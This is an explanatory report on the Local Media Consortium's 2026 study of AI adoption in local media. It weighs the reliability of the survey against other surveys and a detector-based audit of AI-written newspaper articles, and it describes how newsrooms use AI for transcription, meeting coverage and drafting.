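# The Local Media Consortium's 2026 study of AI in local media: wide use, little of it built into the business

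## What did the Local Media Consortium study find?

On 12 November 2026 the Local Media Consortium (LMC), an alliance of more than 150 local media companies in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, released research on how its industry uses artificial intelligence. Local media are the newspapers, radio and television stations and online outlets that serve a town, county or region, including their sales and business departments. The LMC found that 97% of local media organisations use AI assistants (general chat tools such as ChatGPT) and that 16% have embedded AI into repeatable business processes. *Local media widely adopts AI*, a notice of the release in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, leads with both figures.

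The LMC believes that local media have taken up AI quickly, but that significant opportunities remain to apply it to audience growth and to the activities that bring in revenue, which it considers most critical to the companies' long-term survival. The two percentages alone do not establish this. The low rate of embedding means that most companies have not yet made AI part of a routine, but only results from companies that have tried it can show whether doing so would bring them readers or money.

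If the same organisations answered both questions, between 81% and 84% use AI assistants but have not embedded AI, meaning made it part of a fixed process. The share is 81% if all of the 16% that have embedded AI also use assistants. It is 84% if the 3% that use no assistant have all embedded AI some other way, for instance through a supplier's software. Either way, about five organisations use assistants without embedding AI for each one that has embedded it.

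### Who the consortium represents

Nieman Lab's *Local news orgs missed out on political ad money in 2024* (2025) names among the LMC's members two big-city newspapers, The Boston Globe and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution; two newspaper chains, McClatchy and Lee Enterprises; the public broadcaster Connecticut Public; and the television company Circle City Broadcasting. Together the members run more than 5,000 outlets, an average of more than 30 per company. The chains raise that average, and many members are far smaller. Three associations also belong: LION, for independent online publishers; NAHP, for Hispanic publications; and AAN, for alternative newspapers. Their own members can use some LMC services.

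The LMC offers these companies bargaining power, since a group that negotiates for thousands of outlets has more leverage over Google or Meta than a single county newspaper does. In a February 2026 release, *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026*, the LMC put its combined audience at 200 million unique monthly visitors. It uses that scale to seek lower costs and higher revenue from technology and service providers, including Google, Meta and the advertising company AdCellerant. The LMC estimates that the partnerships and related projects are worth more than $60 million a year to members, up from its estimate of $50 million in late 2024. An average outlet's share of $60 million would be about $12,000, though nothing suggests that the benefit is spread evenly.

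The LMC also arranges shared technical help through Digital On-Demand Services, a programme it launched with Google. The programme matches publishers with consultants and technologists whom the LMC has vetted, at rates it has negotiated in advance. In an early trial, it helped Rappahannock Media, a small publisher in Virginia that had bought a local news site and needed to move an archive of more than 20,000 stories, photographs and other items. The publisher had no staff who could do this, and vendors quoted more than $10,000 for six months' work. The LMC defined the scope of the project and found a contractor, Adept.li, that finished sooner and for substantially less. The example comes from the LMC's own publicity, so it is a favourable one, but it illustrates how small publishers often know what they need and have nobody to build it.

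Most of the LMC's public statements about its members' use of AI come from Fran Wills, its chief executive. Wills has been with the group since July 2018, according to the programme of the industry conference Digital Connections.

### Using an assistant and embedding AI

The study mainly contrasts two ways of working, both of which can use the same underlying technology. An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers requests typed in ordinary language, usually with text. It runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of writing. The user decides when to use it, what to paste in, how to phrase the request and what to do with the result. Starting takes minutes and needs no change to the company's other software, which is likely one reason why nearly every organisation can report some use.

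Embedded AI is AI built into a repeatable business process, so that a defined task runs the same way each time, with a named owner and a check on the output. AI is not embedded if, for example, one sales representative at a newspaper asks ChatGPT to draft a proposal for a furniture shop, while another writes a different prompt or none. The draft may be good, but neither representative leaves anything a new colleague could reuse.

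To embed the same task, the department would first decide what triggers it, perhaps the entry of a new prospect in the customer database. It would then arrange for the model to receive the shop's past campaigns, current prices and audience figures for the area. The model would fill in a standard proposal, and a sales manager would check the prices and audience claims before it went out. Somebody would run the process, keep the template current and notice when the drafts got worse. The model might be the one the representative was already using, but the department would have added clean data, connections between systems, an agreed standard and a person responsible for the result.

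AI can be embedded in a process that isn't fully automated, such as one where an editor reviews every draft. A fixed prompt that staff run each morning under written rules comes close to an embedded process. Heavy use of assistants is not enough, because a company where every employee consults a chatbot all day may still have no task that AI performs consistently.

The distinction between general-purpose assistants and automated workflows matters to the LMC's claim about audience and revenue because much of that work involves many small decisions. Digiday's *The state of AI in media* makes the same distinction. Ferreira, an interviewee in the piece, gives three examples of work that people alone cannot run in enough detail: dynamic pricing, in which different readers see different subscription offers; paywall logic, the rules that decide when a reader must pay to continue; and lifecycle campaigns,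 the series of messages a subscriber receives between joining and renewing. The software company Piano sponsored the piece and sells tools for this kind of work, so it had a reason to stress the need. The practical point still holds, because a marketing manager who can ask an assistant for ten subject lines for a renewal email cannot use a chat window to choose an offer for each of several thousand readers every day. A company that uses AI only through chat mostly can't do these tasks.

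### The AI Accelerator

Ten weeks before the study came out, on 2 September 2026, the LMC announced a programme meant to help members close this gap. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Local Media Consortium launches AI accelerator to assess publisher readiness*, describes how the AI Accelerator works and interviews Wills about it. (The article is itself a product of the practice it covers: its publisher, The Media Copilot, drafted it with AI and then had it edited.)

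The programme centres on an AI Readiness and Digital Tech Stack Assessment, which the LMC conducts with the company Stellis AI. A tech stack is the set of software a business runs on. For a local publisher, that usually means the systems for writing and publishing stories, managing subscriptions and billing, serving ads, storing customer data and measuring traffic. The assessment matters because embedded AI can only work with data it can access. If subscriber records and reading habits are stored in separate systems that share no identifier, a model can't use a reader's habits to predict whether that reader is about to cancel.

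Each participating company receives its own findings and recommendations, based on its technology, its operating priorities and where AI might help. In its announcement, carried by MarTech Series as *Local Media Consortium Launches AI Accelerator* (2026), the LMC said the programme would also shape its future training, resources and services. In October, the LMC and its partner Borrell Associates also announced a benchmarking study of AI in small and mid-sized businesses, the companies that buy local advertising (Local Media Consortium, 2026).

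The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, funds the Accelerator through the News Media Help Desk. The LMC and the Reynolds Journalism Institute, a research centre at the University of Missouri, launched the Help Desk in December 2025 to give local newsrooms guides, a database for comparing software, and access to the LMC's on-demand experts. Randy Picht, the institute's executive director, said in its *News Media Help Desk* that they did so because starting a news website is easy but sustaining good journalism is hard. The LMC had already announced in November 2024 that Knight would invest $2.5 million in the partnership. That money helps pay for the on-demand services through 2027. The institute says the target is 300 publisher projects a year by the third year. Abu-Fadel gives no separate sum for the Accelerator.

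Wills said in September, "We know that publishers are using AI, but the coordination is scattered within organizations." That closely fits the November figures, since one would expect scattered use where 97% have assistants and 16% have embedded processes. Individuals find their own uses, and nobody turns the good ones into a shared way of working. Wills considers a company ready when it understands which real workflow problems the technology can solve and has enough leadership support and technical skill to get past experiments. The LMC's constituency had shown some interest in this, with 46% of respondents to its recent industry survey naming AI for operations as a top trend for 2026.

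Wills recommends training managers and staff, and warns against buying expensive software before a company has worked out which bottleneck it wants to remove. Wills also advises against investing in AI only to cut jobs or speed up repetitive tasks, with no plan for the time it frees. Ideally, AI would take over routine preparation, research and analysis, and staff would move to investigative reporting or to new services that would otherwise cost too much.

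This helps to explain why the November release focused on readers and revenue rather than presenting 97% adoption as a success. Producing the same newspaper with fewer hours of work helps a publisher, but the publisher still needs readers and revenue. Wills told Abu-Fadel that savings alone will not pay for a newsroom if AI search sharply reduces publishers' visits from search engines, and reported seeing such losses across the membership. AI search answers a question with text written by a model, so the user may never click through to the publisher. In response, the LMC is pursuing collective licensing of members' content.

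It is unclear whether the 97% and 16% figures came from the Accelerator's assessment or a separate survey. It is also unclear how many organisations took part and when, how the LMC worded its questions, whether the results differ by department, and what the LMC recommends based on them. The wording matters most for the 16% figure, because "embedded" could mean anything from one automated newsletter to a company-wide system.

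### Organisations and newsrooms

The LMC's figures describe local media organisations as a whole, including departments such as advertising, subscriptions and accounts as well as newsrooms. For its earlier study of the industry in 2024, the Local Media Consortium (2025) surveyed staff in sales, operations, information technology and finance as well as editorial staff. Nieman Lab counted 87 companies in that survey, which was also open to non-members. About two thirds were newspapers and 27% were broadcasters, and more than half of the respondents were smaller community outlets.

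So the 97% doesn't measure the share of newsrooms or journalists that write news with AI. A company where one advertising manager drafts emails with ChatGPT could answer yes to a question about AI assistants, and so could a company where every reporter uses Claude to search court records. The 16% is similarly broad. "Business processes" might mean handling invoices or forecasting advertising sales, and a publisher could have embedded AI in both while its editors keep it out of the news pages.

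## How reliable are the figures, and do other measurements agree?

The LMC's study is probably right that AI use is wide and that little of it is built into the business, but neither of its two figures is precise, and the 97% could be true even if those organisations use AI very little. Estimates of AI use in other surveys range from a third to more than nine tenths of organisations, largely because the researchers asked different people different questions. The much lower figure of about 9%, from an audit of newspaper articles, measures how much published text AI had written, wholly or in part, rather than how many organisations use AI.

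### What a figure like 97% can mean

The 97% is a share of organisations, so a company with one occasional user counts as much as one where most of the staff use an assistant every day. A large organisation is also more likely to count as using AI, since it has more staff who might use it.

If one employee in ten uses an assistant, and colleagues don't influence each other, about 97% of companies with 33 people would have at least one user (the chance of having none is 0.9 to the power of 33, or about 3%), even though 90% of their employees don't use one. In practice, colleagues do copy each other, which concentrates users in fewer companies. Reaching 97% would therefore take a somewhat higher share of staff, though that share could still be a small minority.

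In *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) avoided this problem by separately reporting the proportion of firms using AI, the percentage of staff who use it, the business areas involved and the frequency of use. For local media, the last three measures would be more useful than the first, because a figure of 97% could barely rise even if staff doubled their use next year.

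The meaning of the figures also depends on what each respondent represents. In the LMC's 2024 industry survey, 28% of respondents were companies operating in several markets, according to Nieman Lab. If the 2026 study had a similar mix, one response might cover dozens of outlets and another a single weekly. The person answering for a large chain may also know little about what its individual newspapers do.

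The 16% figure depends even more on wording. The software publishers buy to target ads or recommend stories often contains AI, and it runs the same way every day. If respondents had counted such software, many more than 16% would probably have reported embedded AI. They probably took the question to mean only processes their company had set up itself. Under a broader reading, the gap between using AI and embedding it would be smaller, even if no company changed what it does.

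### Who answers, and who asks

People who are interested in a subject are more likely to complete a survey about it, and this alone can produce a very high figure. For example, if 800 of 1,000 local media companies use AI assistants, and 30% of the users but only 4% of the non-users respond to a survey, the replies come from 240 users and 8 non-users. The result would show 97% of companies using assistants, when the true share is 80%. These response rates are invented, but they are plausible for a voluntary survey with AI in its title.

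The same bias could make the 16% figure too high or too low. If it came from a general survey, companies proud of an automated process might have been keener to respond, which would inflate the figure. If it came from the AI Accelerator's readiness assessments, the participants would be companies that had asked for help. Companies that had already embedded AI would have had less reason to join, so 16% would be too low.

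Surveys in this field often use open invitations. In *AP launches AI readiness survey for local newsrooms*, the news agency Associated Press invited members and non-members to fill in a "readiness scorecard", and planned to use the findings to design a free online course. The LMC similarly offers AI services to the companies it studies, and a finding of high use with little embedding would support demand for those services.

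A sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything, because it decides what counts as "embedded", which questions to ask and which two numbers to put in the headline. The Local Media Consortium's presentation of an earlier survey gives some reason for care. In February 2026 it reported a 383% rise in the share of respondents who named subscriptions as a top challenge, but gave neither the old share nor the new one. The share could have risen from 5% to 24%, or from 15% to 72%, so readers can't tell how common the concern had become.

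Still, the LMC has advantages as a researcher. Its members know it, and it negotiates contracts for them, so they have reason to answer its questions and to be frank about their weaknesses. It can also reach their business staff, whereas an outside academic would more likely reach editors, who may not know whether the billing department has automated anything. The 16% figure is also unflattering to the LMC's members, whom it promotes to advertisers and technology companies. The LMC's interest in the subject is a reason to want to see the questionnaire and the response rate, but the figures deserve provisional acceptance until those are available.

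### How much chance could change the result

Even a fair sample of companies would miss the true share by some amount. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages from small samples, gives the range of true shares that are reasonably consistent with a result. If a share *s* of *n* respondents say yes, the interval contains every true share *p* for which

|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

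The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole population. In about 95% of random samples, the share is within 1.96 standard errors of the population share.

If 5 of 32 respondents answer yes, the sample share is 16% and the interval runs from about 7% to 32%. Those are the lowest and highest true shares that could plausibly produce a sample share of 16%. If the true share were 7%, the standard error would be 4.5 percentage points, and a sample could plausibly come out as much as 9 points too high. If it were 32%, the standard error would be 8.2 points, and a sample could plausibly come out as much as 16 points too low. The simpler textbook method, which adds and subtracts one fixed margin, fails near 0% and 100%. For 31 yes answers out of 32, it gives an upper limit of 103%.

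The LMC's sample size is unclear, so the sizes below are illustrative. The middle one is the number of companies in the LMC's 2024 survey.

| Respondents | Yes answers giving 16% | 95% interval | Yes answers giving 97% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 7% to 32% | 31 | 84% to 99% |
| 87 | 14 | 10% to 25% | 84 | 90% to 99% |
| 200 | 32 | 12% to 22% | 194 | 94% to 99% |

If every respondent answered both questions and counted equally, the survey must have had at least 31 respondents, because no smaller group can produce both 97% and 16% after rounding. Even with a sample that small, the confidence intervals for the two figures are far apart, so chance can't explain the gap between using assistants and embedding AI. But the sample would be too small to tell whether one company in ten or one in four had embedded it.

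These intervals assume a random sample from a large population. If the study covered only the LMC's roughly 150 members and 87 of them had answered, the intervals would be about a third narrower, because more than half of the group would have responded. The intervals don't account for a biased choice of respondents or a vague question, which are probably larger problems for the LMC's figures than sampling error.

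### Other surveys of AI use

Local television newsrooms in the United States report much lower use. *AI and OTT use up, NextGen TV use drops* (September 2025), based on a survey by the broadcast journalists' association RTDNA and Syracuse University, reports that 32.6% of television news directors said they were doing something with AI, up from 26.6% a year earlier. If the share kept rising by six points a year, it would be only about 40% by the time of the LMC's study, so the later date explains little of the difference unless adoption sped up sharply.

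The wording of the question probably explains more. A news director asked "What is your station doing with AI?" is likely to think of a project the station has chosen to run, and may not count a producer who asks a chatbot to shorten a script. If so, the RTDNA figure measures use that is more deliberate than someone at the company using AI, but less formal than a repeatable process with an owner, which are the LMC's two categories. It also covers only newsrooms, while the LMC counted whole companies.

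AI use among publishers in general is much closer to the LMC's 97%. Digiday reported that publishers' use of AI tools more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. An automated summary of Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc. are approaching AI in 2026* gives the share as 42% in 2022 and 93% in the last quarter of 2025. These publishers include national companies with far more money than a county newspaper, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the LMC's figure is unremarkable for a survey that asks publishing companies whether they use AI at all.

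The LMC's own annual survey can't confirm the 97% because it asked a different question, which was what trends respondents were watching for 2026. It ran from 22 September to 17 October 2025 and covered executives and other professionals from member and non-member companies. McCormick (2026) reports in *Digital Gold Rush*, a column for newspaper managers, that 60% named new advertising models, 56% audience engagement and 46% AI for operations. The first two had overtaken AI since the previous survey. This doesn't show that AI use fell, since a company that already relies on a tool may well stop calling it a trend to watch.

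Damian Radcliffe surveyed more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2025 and found that more of them used AI to edit than to write. More than half used it to edit their work, and only about a third used it to generate text. The survey concentrated on the global south and emerging economies, so the percentages may not apply to American local media. Editing may well be the more common use there too, since it hands less of the work to AI.

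The Associated Press surveyed American local newsrooms for *Artificial Intelligence in Local News* (2022) to learn how ready they were to use AI. It suspected that awareness and use had spread among large publishers without reaching small ones. Nearly 200 newsrooms across all 50 states responded, and the researchers interviewed more than two dozen local news leaders, according to beSpacific's notice of the report. The report came out months before ChatGPT, when using AI generally meant buying or building a specialised tool, for instance to transcribe recordings or sort an archive. Chat assistants removed that need, which makes a jump to near-universal use among companies believable.

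A different kind of research supports the LMC's second claim, that local media have done little with AI for their business. *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a report that Djordje Padejski produced with Arizona State University's Knight Center for the Future of News. Padejski examined 160 newsroom AI projects from 2022 to 2025 and conducted interviews. Newsrooms worried most about the threat AI poses to their business, but they had built the least in that area. Werdmuller adds that newsrooms rarely experiment with their business models without outside help.

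Padejski's catalogue of projects may undercount business uses, because publishers have good reason to publicise a tool that finds stories in council minutes and to keep quiet about one that sets subscription prices. Still, the catalogue doesn't depend on how a manager interprets the word "embedded", and its findings are consistent with those of the LMC's study.

Organisations outside local media also report low readiness. Abu-Fadel cites research by the data software company Cloudera in which 7% of organisations considered themselves fully prepared to integrate AI. Cloudera sells products that help organisations prepare, so its figure needs the same caution as the LMC's.

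### How much AI text newspapers publish

Researchers can also examine what newspapers publish instead of using a questionnaire. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text.

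Pangram divides an article into segments, scores each one and then labels the whole article. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated, meaning that a model wrote most or all of the text, and another 3.9% mixed, meaning that a person apparently wrote some segments and a model others. Together these make up the study's headline figure of 9.1%. The mixed label doesn't show how the work was divided, since a reporter might have asked a model to polish two paragraphs or might have rewritten half of a model's draft.

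#### Can the detector be trusted?

The main worry with such programs is that they will attribute human-written articles to AI, a false positive. Pangram's makers report a false positive rate of 0.001% on news text, and a separate evaluation by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with ChatGPT. It flagged 5 of them, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 articles it flagged in the main collection would be false positives.

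That check used opinion pieces from three national newspapers, and a detector might do worse on the formulaic prose of a small-town sports report. A second set of articles eases this concern. It contains 20,132 articles on subjects including local government and community sports, all by ten reporters whose recent work Pangram had flagged several times. Pangram found almost no AI text in their work before November 2022. The share then rose to 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. If Pangram were flagging these reporters only because of their style, it should have flagged their older articles too.

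The researchers also ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 that Pangram had labeled human and on 392 of the 500 that it had labeled AI-generated. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement on the second group to the way each program handles mixed text. Even if Pangram was wrong about all 108 articles in that group on which the two disagreed, the share of AI-generated articles would fall only from 5.2% to about 4.1%.

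Pangram's developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, are among the study's co-authors, so this study too involves a company with an interest in the results. The outside evaluation and the older articles make that less of a concern. Limited coverage is a bigger problem. The researchers began with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept only the roughly one quarter that were reachable and had a working feed of new stories. The study also leaves out print-only newspapers.

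#### Differences between newspapers

AI text was more common in smaller newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000, and 1.7% in larger ones. When the researchers gave each newspaper equal weight, the gap narrowed to 8.5% against 5.0%. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover only about half of the newspapers. Even so, the result reverses the pattern the Associated Press suspected in 2022. Small newspapers may still have fewer specialised AI systems than large ones, but they now appear to publish more machine-written text.

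Ownership made a larger difference than size. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own many small newspapers, both had rates above 15%, while Hearst was below 1%. The owners also used AI for different subjects. Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports at Advance Publications, a use the company discloses. At Boone, it flagged 68% of science and technology articles and 56% of lifestyle articles. Lee Enterprises, an LMC member, had a rate of 15% in its foreign policy coverage. These figures are Pangram's estimates, and Russell and colleagues warn against treating them as accusations or as a ranking. But the differences suggest that decisions at head office matter a great deal, since all these companies had access to the same technology.

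Pangram flagged 8% of English articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation of human writing probably isn't the main cause of the difference. When the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again, translation usually made the text look less like AI writing. They did not test translation by people or by other software.

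#### Disclosure

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for a notice telling readers that AI had been used. Seven had one, and the other 193 did not (96.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 93.0% to 98.3%). Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had a policy that allowed it, and 2 prohibited AI content but had published a flagged article. Those two cases might be detector errors, or a writer might have broken the rule without the editor noticing.

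The lack of disclosure matters partly because the flagged articles were less accurate. The researchers reviewed 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand and found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. The errors included fabricated quotations and wrong dates.

All of these results describe the summer of 2025, more than a year before the LMC's study. The share of AI text may well have risen since then, although its growth among the ten reporters, who were heavy users, had already slowed between 2024 and 2025. The researchers have promised to add new articles to a public dashboard.

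### Why 97% and 9% do not conflict

The LMC counted companies, while Russell and colleagues counted articles. For example, at a newspaper with 20 employees that publishes 100 articles a week, reporters might use an AI assistant to transcribe interviews and search long documents, and advertising staff might use one to draft proposals, while a person writes every story. The newspaper would count toward the LMC's 97%, but the text audit's detector would have no AI-written text to find in its 100 articles, even if the whole staff used AI every day.

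Much of the industry may work this way, since half of the publishers Digiday surveyed used AI only for internal purposes, according to a summary of the research. Machine-written text also seems to come from a small group of people, and a company needs only one of them to count as a user. In the newspaper audit, 1,453 of the 34,608 writers, about 4%, had any AI content in their articles.

AI text can also reach a newspaper without anyone there using AI. In the *Calexico Chronicle*, a local newspaper in California, Pangram classified an article as human-written but flagged a quotation that a model had probably written. The reporter most likely got it from the person or organisation quoted. A survey of that newsroom might have missed it, because the reporter may not have known that the quotation was AI-generated.

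## What do local newsrooms use AI for?

Local newsrooms mostly use AI to do existing work faster. They use it to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, draft routine items, edit copy and turn stories from one format into another. Some also use it to follow public meetings when they have no reporter to send. Established newsrooms generally have a journalist read the result before they publish it. A few new outlets leave nearly all production to AI, and some of those publish without anyone reading the text first.

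### What newsrooms have built

Djordje Padejski's catalogue of newsroom AI projects gives the widest view. It lists 160 projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025, according to the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, Padejski's own summary of the work. The catalogue includes only what newsrooms have made public, so it misses reporters who privately paste notes into a chatbot, and probably many tools that failed before anyone announced them. Large national outlets, well-funded digital publishers and some nonprofits account for most of the activity, so the catalogue is a better guide to them than to county newspapers.

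Most of the projects use AI to summarise, draft, transcribe, translate or automate routine steps. Others let newsrooms cover more than their staff could read or hear, for example by monitoring public meetings and podcasts or analysing large document sets. A small minority help residents with practical matters such as property taxes, evictions and restaurant inspections. Padejski concludes that newsrooms have sped up what they already did, without fundamentally changing how they produce, distribute or fund journalism.

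The 160 projects are launches, so the total doesn't show how many are still in use. Individual cases suggest why some projects end. The Beacon built custom chatbots to help make news quizzes, but its readers did not take to them, according to Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI*. Black Indy Live, an Indianapolis outlet, gave up its AI-generated newsreader, Rae, because OpenAI discontinued the video tool behind it. Gannett, the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, paused its AI-written recaps of high school sports in 2023 after people criticised their quality. Local newsrooms had wanted that kind of tool. The Associated Press surveyed them for its 2022 report and concluded that most needed to automate basic information, such as school sports scores, according to The Journalist's Resource.

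Everyday use is more modest than a list of projects suggests. Tracey Compton, the public editor for Indianapolis, described how the city's newsrooms use AI for Poynter (2026), a journalism training institute. The public broadcaster WFYI, the Indiana Capital Chronicle, Mirror Indy and Chalkbeat Indiana used it for transcription. WFYI otherwise used it only for captions. Only Black Indy Live used AI freely, for graphics, promotion and polishing stories. Its editor sees AI as a way to compete with larger newsrooms.

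### Recordings and public meetings

After an interview, the reporter uploads the recording to a service such as Otter, which transcribes it. The reporter then corrects the transcript against the recording and quotes from it. WFYI calls its rule "person-first/person-last" because a person conducts the interview and a person corrects the transcript. Its news director, Sarah Neal-Estes, told Compton that Otter's transcripts always contain mistakes. Reporters type less this way, and the story need not include any AI-written sentences.

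For public meetings, a second model can also write a report from the transcript. Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, built the Arizona site Tucson Daily Brief as a spare-time project and covers meetings this way. Software transcribes a meeting's streamed audio, and a language model drafts a report from the transcript. De Leon checks the draft against the transcript, then edits and approves it, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), which an AI journalist wrote under human review. A published report on the city council names the model that drafted it and the person who edited it.

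Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that De Leon considers these drafts about 90% ready for publication. The remaining 10% may still take a lot of work, because the editor doesn't know in advance where the problems are. Checking a draft against the transcript will catch anything the drafting model added, but not words the transcription software got wrong, because the same mistake is in both texts. De Leon has found that the software can get Spanish-language names wrong, which matters in Tucson, and editors can confirm those names only from the recording or an official document.

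A transcript preserves details that a hurried reporter might drop. When the Tucson City Council approved a Costco store, the site's report led with the vote but also included a request from people at the meeting for a city-owned utility. But a transcript covers only what was said at the meeting. To find out whether Costco was also coming to nearby Oro Valley, De Leon asked the town, the developer and the company. The town confirmed that it was talking to Costco, the developer was open to a big store, and Costco declined to comment. De Leon reported the story through these enquiries and used AI to help write it.

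The Connecticut Mirror, a nonprofit newsroom, uses meeting transcripts to find stories rather than to write them. It hired Angela Eichhorst to build tools that transcribe and summarise municipal meetings across the state's 169 towns, most of which its reporters can't regularly visit, according to thehuman2ai's *CT Mirror AI for local journalism*, a summary of a Poynter case study. Finding leads this way is safer than writing stories from transcripts, because a reporter who follows up a misheard name will discover the error on the first phone call, but it is also less productive, because each lead still needs a reporter's time.

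Several small ventures sell or give away meeting summaries, with mixed success. Winston Chen and David Trilling started Inside Arlington in Massachusetts in 2023 after residents complained that they could not attend the town's hours-long meetings. One AI system transcribes the audio, another summarises it, and Trilling checks the summary for errors. They offered the tool to nonprofit outlets in nearby towns, but it hadn't caught on when GBH News, the news service of Boston's public broadcaster, spoke to Chen. In Maine, Tom Cochran and David Mortlock began planning an AI company because they had no time to watch their town's meetings. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) describes the resulting experiment as surprisingly well received.

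Some journalists don't want summaries to replace attending meetings. Chalkbeat Indiana transcribes some meetings but still sends reporters to the important ones. City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, trains and pays residents to take notes at public meetings through its Documenters programme. It designed its first AI feature for the people who attend, as it explains in *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026).

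### Drafts from press releases and notes

Gannett, now called USA Today Co., uses AI to write up community announcements for several of its titles near Boston, including the MetroWest Daily News and the Milford Daily News. A tool called Espresso drafts an article from an announcement, and a journalist reviews and edits the draft. GBH News found many of these stories under the byline of one reporter, Beth McDermott, and the company confirmed that she is a real person. According to a note at the end of the stories, which links to the company's ethics policy, journalists took part in every step.

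The company says that this expands coverage and frees journalists for more in-depth reporting. That is plausible for notices of fairs and fundraising dinners, but showing it would require counting the hours saved and tracking what reporters did with them. Burt Herman, who co-founded a nonprofit for media innovation, told GBH News that readers can't tell from the disclosure how much of a story came from AI and how much from McDermott's own reporting. An announcement also gives its sender's version of events, and a model can make it read like independent reporting. The editor therefore has to check whether the announcement is true and what it omits, as well as whether the draft matches it.

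The Baltimore Times asks readers and local organisations to submit material on a standard form. An AI model turns each submission into a draft in the newspaper's editorial voice, and a person reviews the draft before publication. The form probably helps because it can require the names, dates and places that a model might otherwise invent. The publisher, Paris Brown, wants the system to increase output and attract younger readers, but has not yet given figures for either.

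This was one of four experiments that the Local Media Association, an industry group, presented from its AI Community Journalism Lab. The lab has helped 21 publishers test AI with money from the Walton Family Foundation. The association notes in *2025 News Consumer Insights* (2025) that the publishers came from two of its existing programmes, so they were already looking for help with their business. It also chose which four to showcase before most of the others had finished. The results are best read as examples of what a small newsroom can try, since the other 17 publishers may have had less to show.

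At Cleveland.com and The Plain Dealer, AI writes stories from material the newsroom's reporters gather. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the top editor wrote in a column that some reporters there now do almost no writing and leave it to "AI rewrite specialists". The title recalls the rewrite desk at older newspapers, where reporters phoned in their facts and a colleague in the office wrote the story.

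This arrangement has a better factual basis than a rewritten announcement, because a journalist has chosen whom to ask and can recognise a mistake in the draft. Its main drawback is that a fluent draft can hide missing facts, which reporters often notice when they try to write the paragraph themselves. Whether that happens in Cleveland would depend on how closely the reporters read the drafts and how often they go back to their sources.

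Many newsrooms do not let AI write whole articles. Mirror Indy does not use generative AI to write any part of an article, and The Beacon will not use it to write full stories. Nexstar, which owns the Indianapolis television stations FOX59 and CBS4, requires its staff to do all writing and reporting.

### Editing, headlines and the printed page

In the same Lab, the Southeast Missourian tested using AI to comment on drafts written by its reporters. Its owner, Rust Communications, wanted to know whether AI could improve stories more efficiently than traditional copy-editing, which has become less common as newspapers have shrunk. The comments include questions the reporter should have asked or answered in the story, and the reporter decides what to change.

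Some 79% of reporters and 89% of editors said the analysis improved story quality, but these are opinions from within the company that ran the test. A stronger test would have editors grade stories without knowing which had gone through the tool. The change in reporters' habits is more persuasive. Some began using the system before they had finished reporting, to prepare for interviews and find follow-up angles. Jon Rust, the company's president, said that young reporters found its comments less intimidating than a human editor's. Errors also do little harm here, because a reporter can ignore a bad suggestion and readers will never see it.

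Writing headlines works similarly. The model suggests headlines for a finished article, and an editor picks one, rewrites it or ignores them all. Ryan Kellett, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told GBH News that headlines and article summaries are among the common uses of generative AI in journalism. Gannett shows readers such summaries as "key points" beneath its headlines. Padejski found that AI products shown to readers were far more prone to damaging errors than tools used only by staff.

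AI can also shorten stories for print, but it does poorly at page layout. EJ Fox develops Newskick, a print production tool, for NEWSWELL, an Arizona State University organisation that has acquired small news operations. In the Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight*, Fox says models are reasonably good at summarising an article or cutting an 800-word story to fit a 500-word space. When Fox let a model lay out a whole newspaper, it made choices no experienced editor would make about the front page, pictures and advertisements. The results were poor even with a person correcting them. An editor can check a shortened story against the original and the required length, but choosing a front page requires a sense of what matters in the town that week.

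### Documents, archives and translation

Newsrooms also use AI to search collections of documents too large for a reporter to read. In a typical system, software splits the documents into passages and finds those closest in meaning to the reporter's question, and a model answers from them. The reporter then checks the answer against the original passages. The Connecticut Mirror's data editor had built four such internal tools before Eichhorst arrived, each for a different set of Connecticut documents, such as the state's laws. At Axios Indianapolis, reporters use ChatGPT to analyse data and sort through documents. Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota says reporters working on a single story increasingly use Google's NotebookLM, which organises the notes, interviews and documents they upload.

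A reporter who opens the cited passage will notice a wrong answer, but won't notice if the system missed a relevant document. These tools are therefore better at finding evidence than at proving that none exists.

The Durango Herald in Colorado has a chatbot on its website, a friendly Sasquatch named "Harold", that searches the newspaper's archive for readers and accepts news tips. Within minutes of its launch, a reader used it to report that a child had been injured in a chairlift accident. The newsroom had not heard about the accident, so it made calls to confirm the story and then broke the news. This is the Lab's most striking result, though an ordinary tip form might have worked as well. The reader may have sent the chatbot a message they would not have emailed, but a single case can't establish that.

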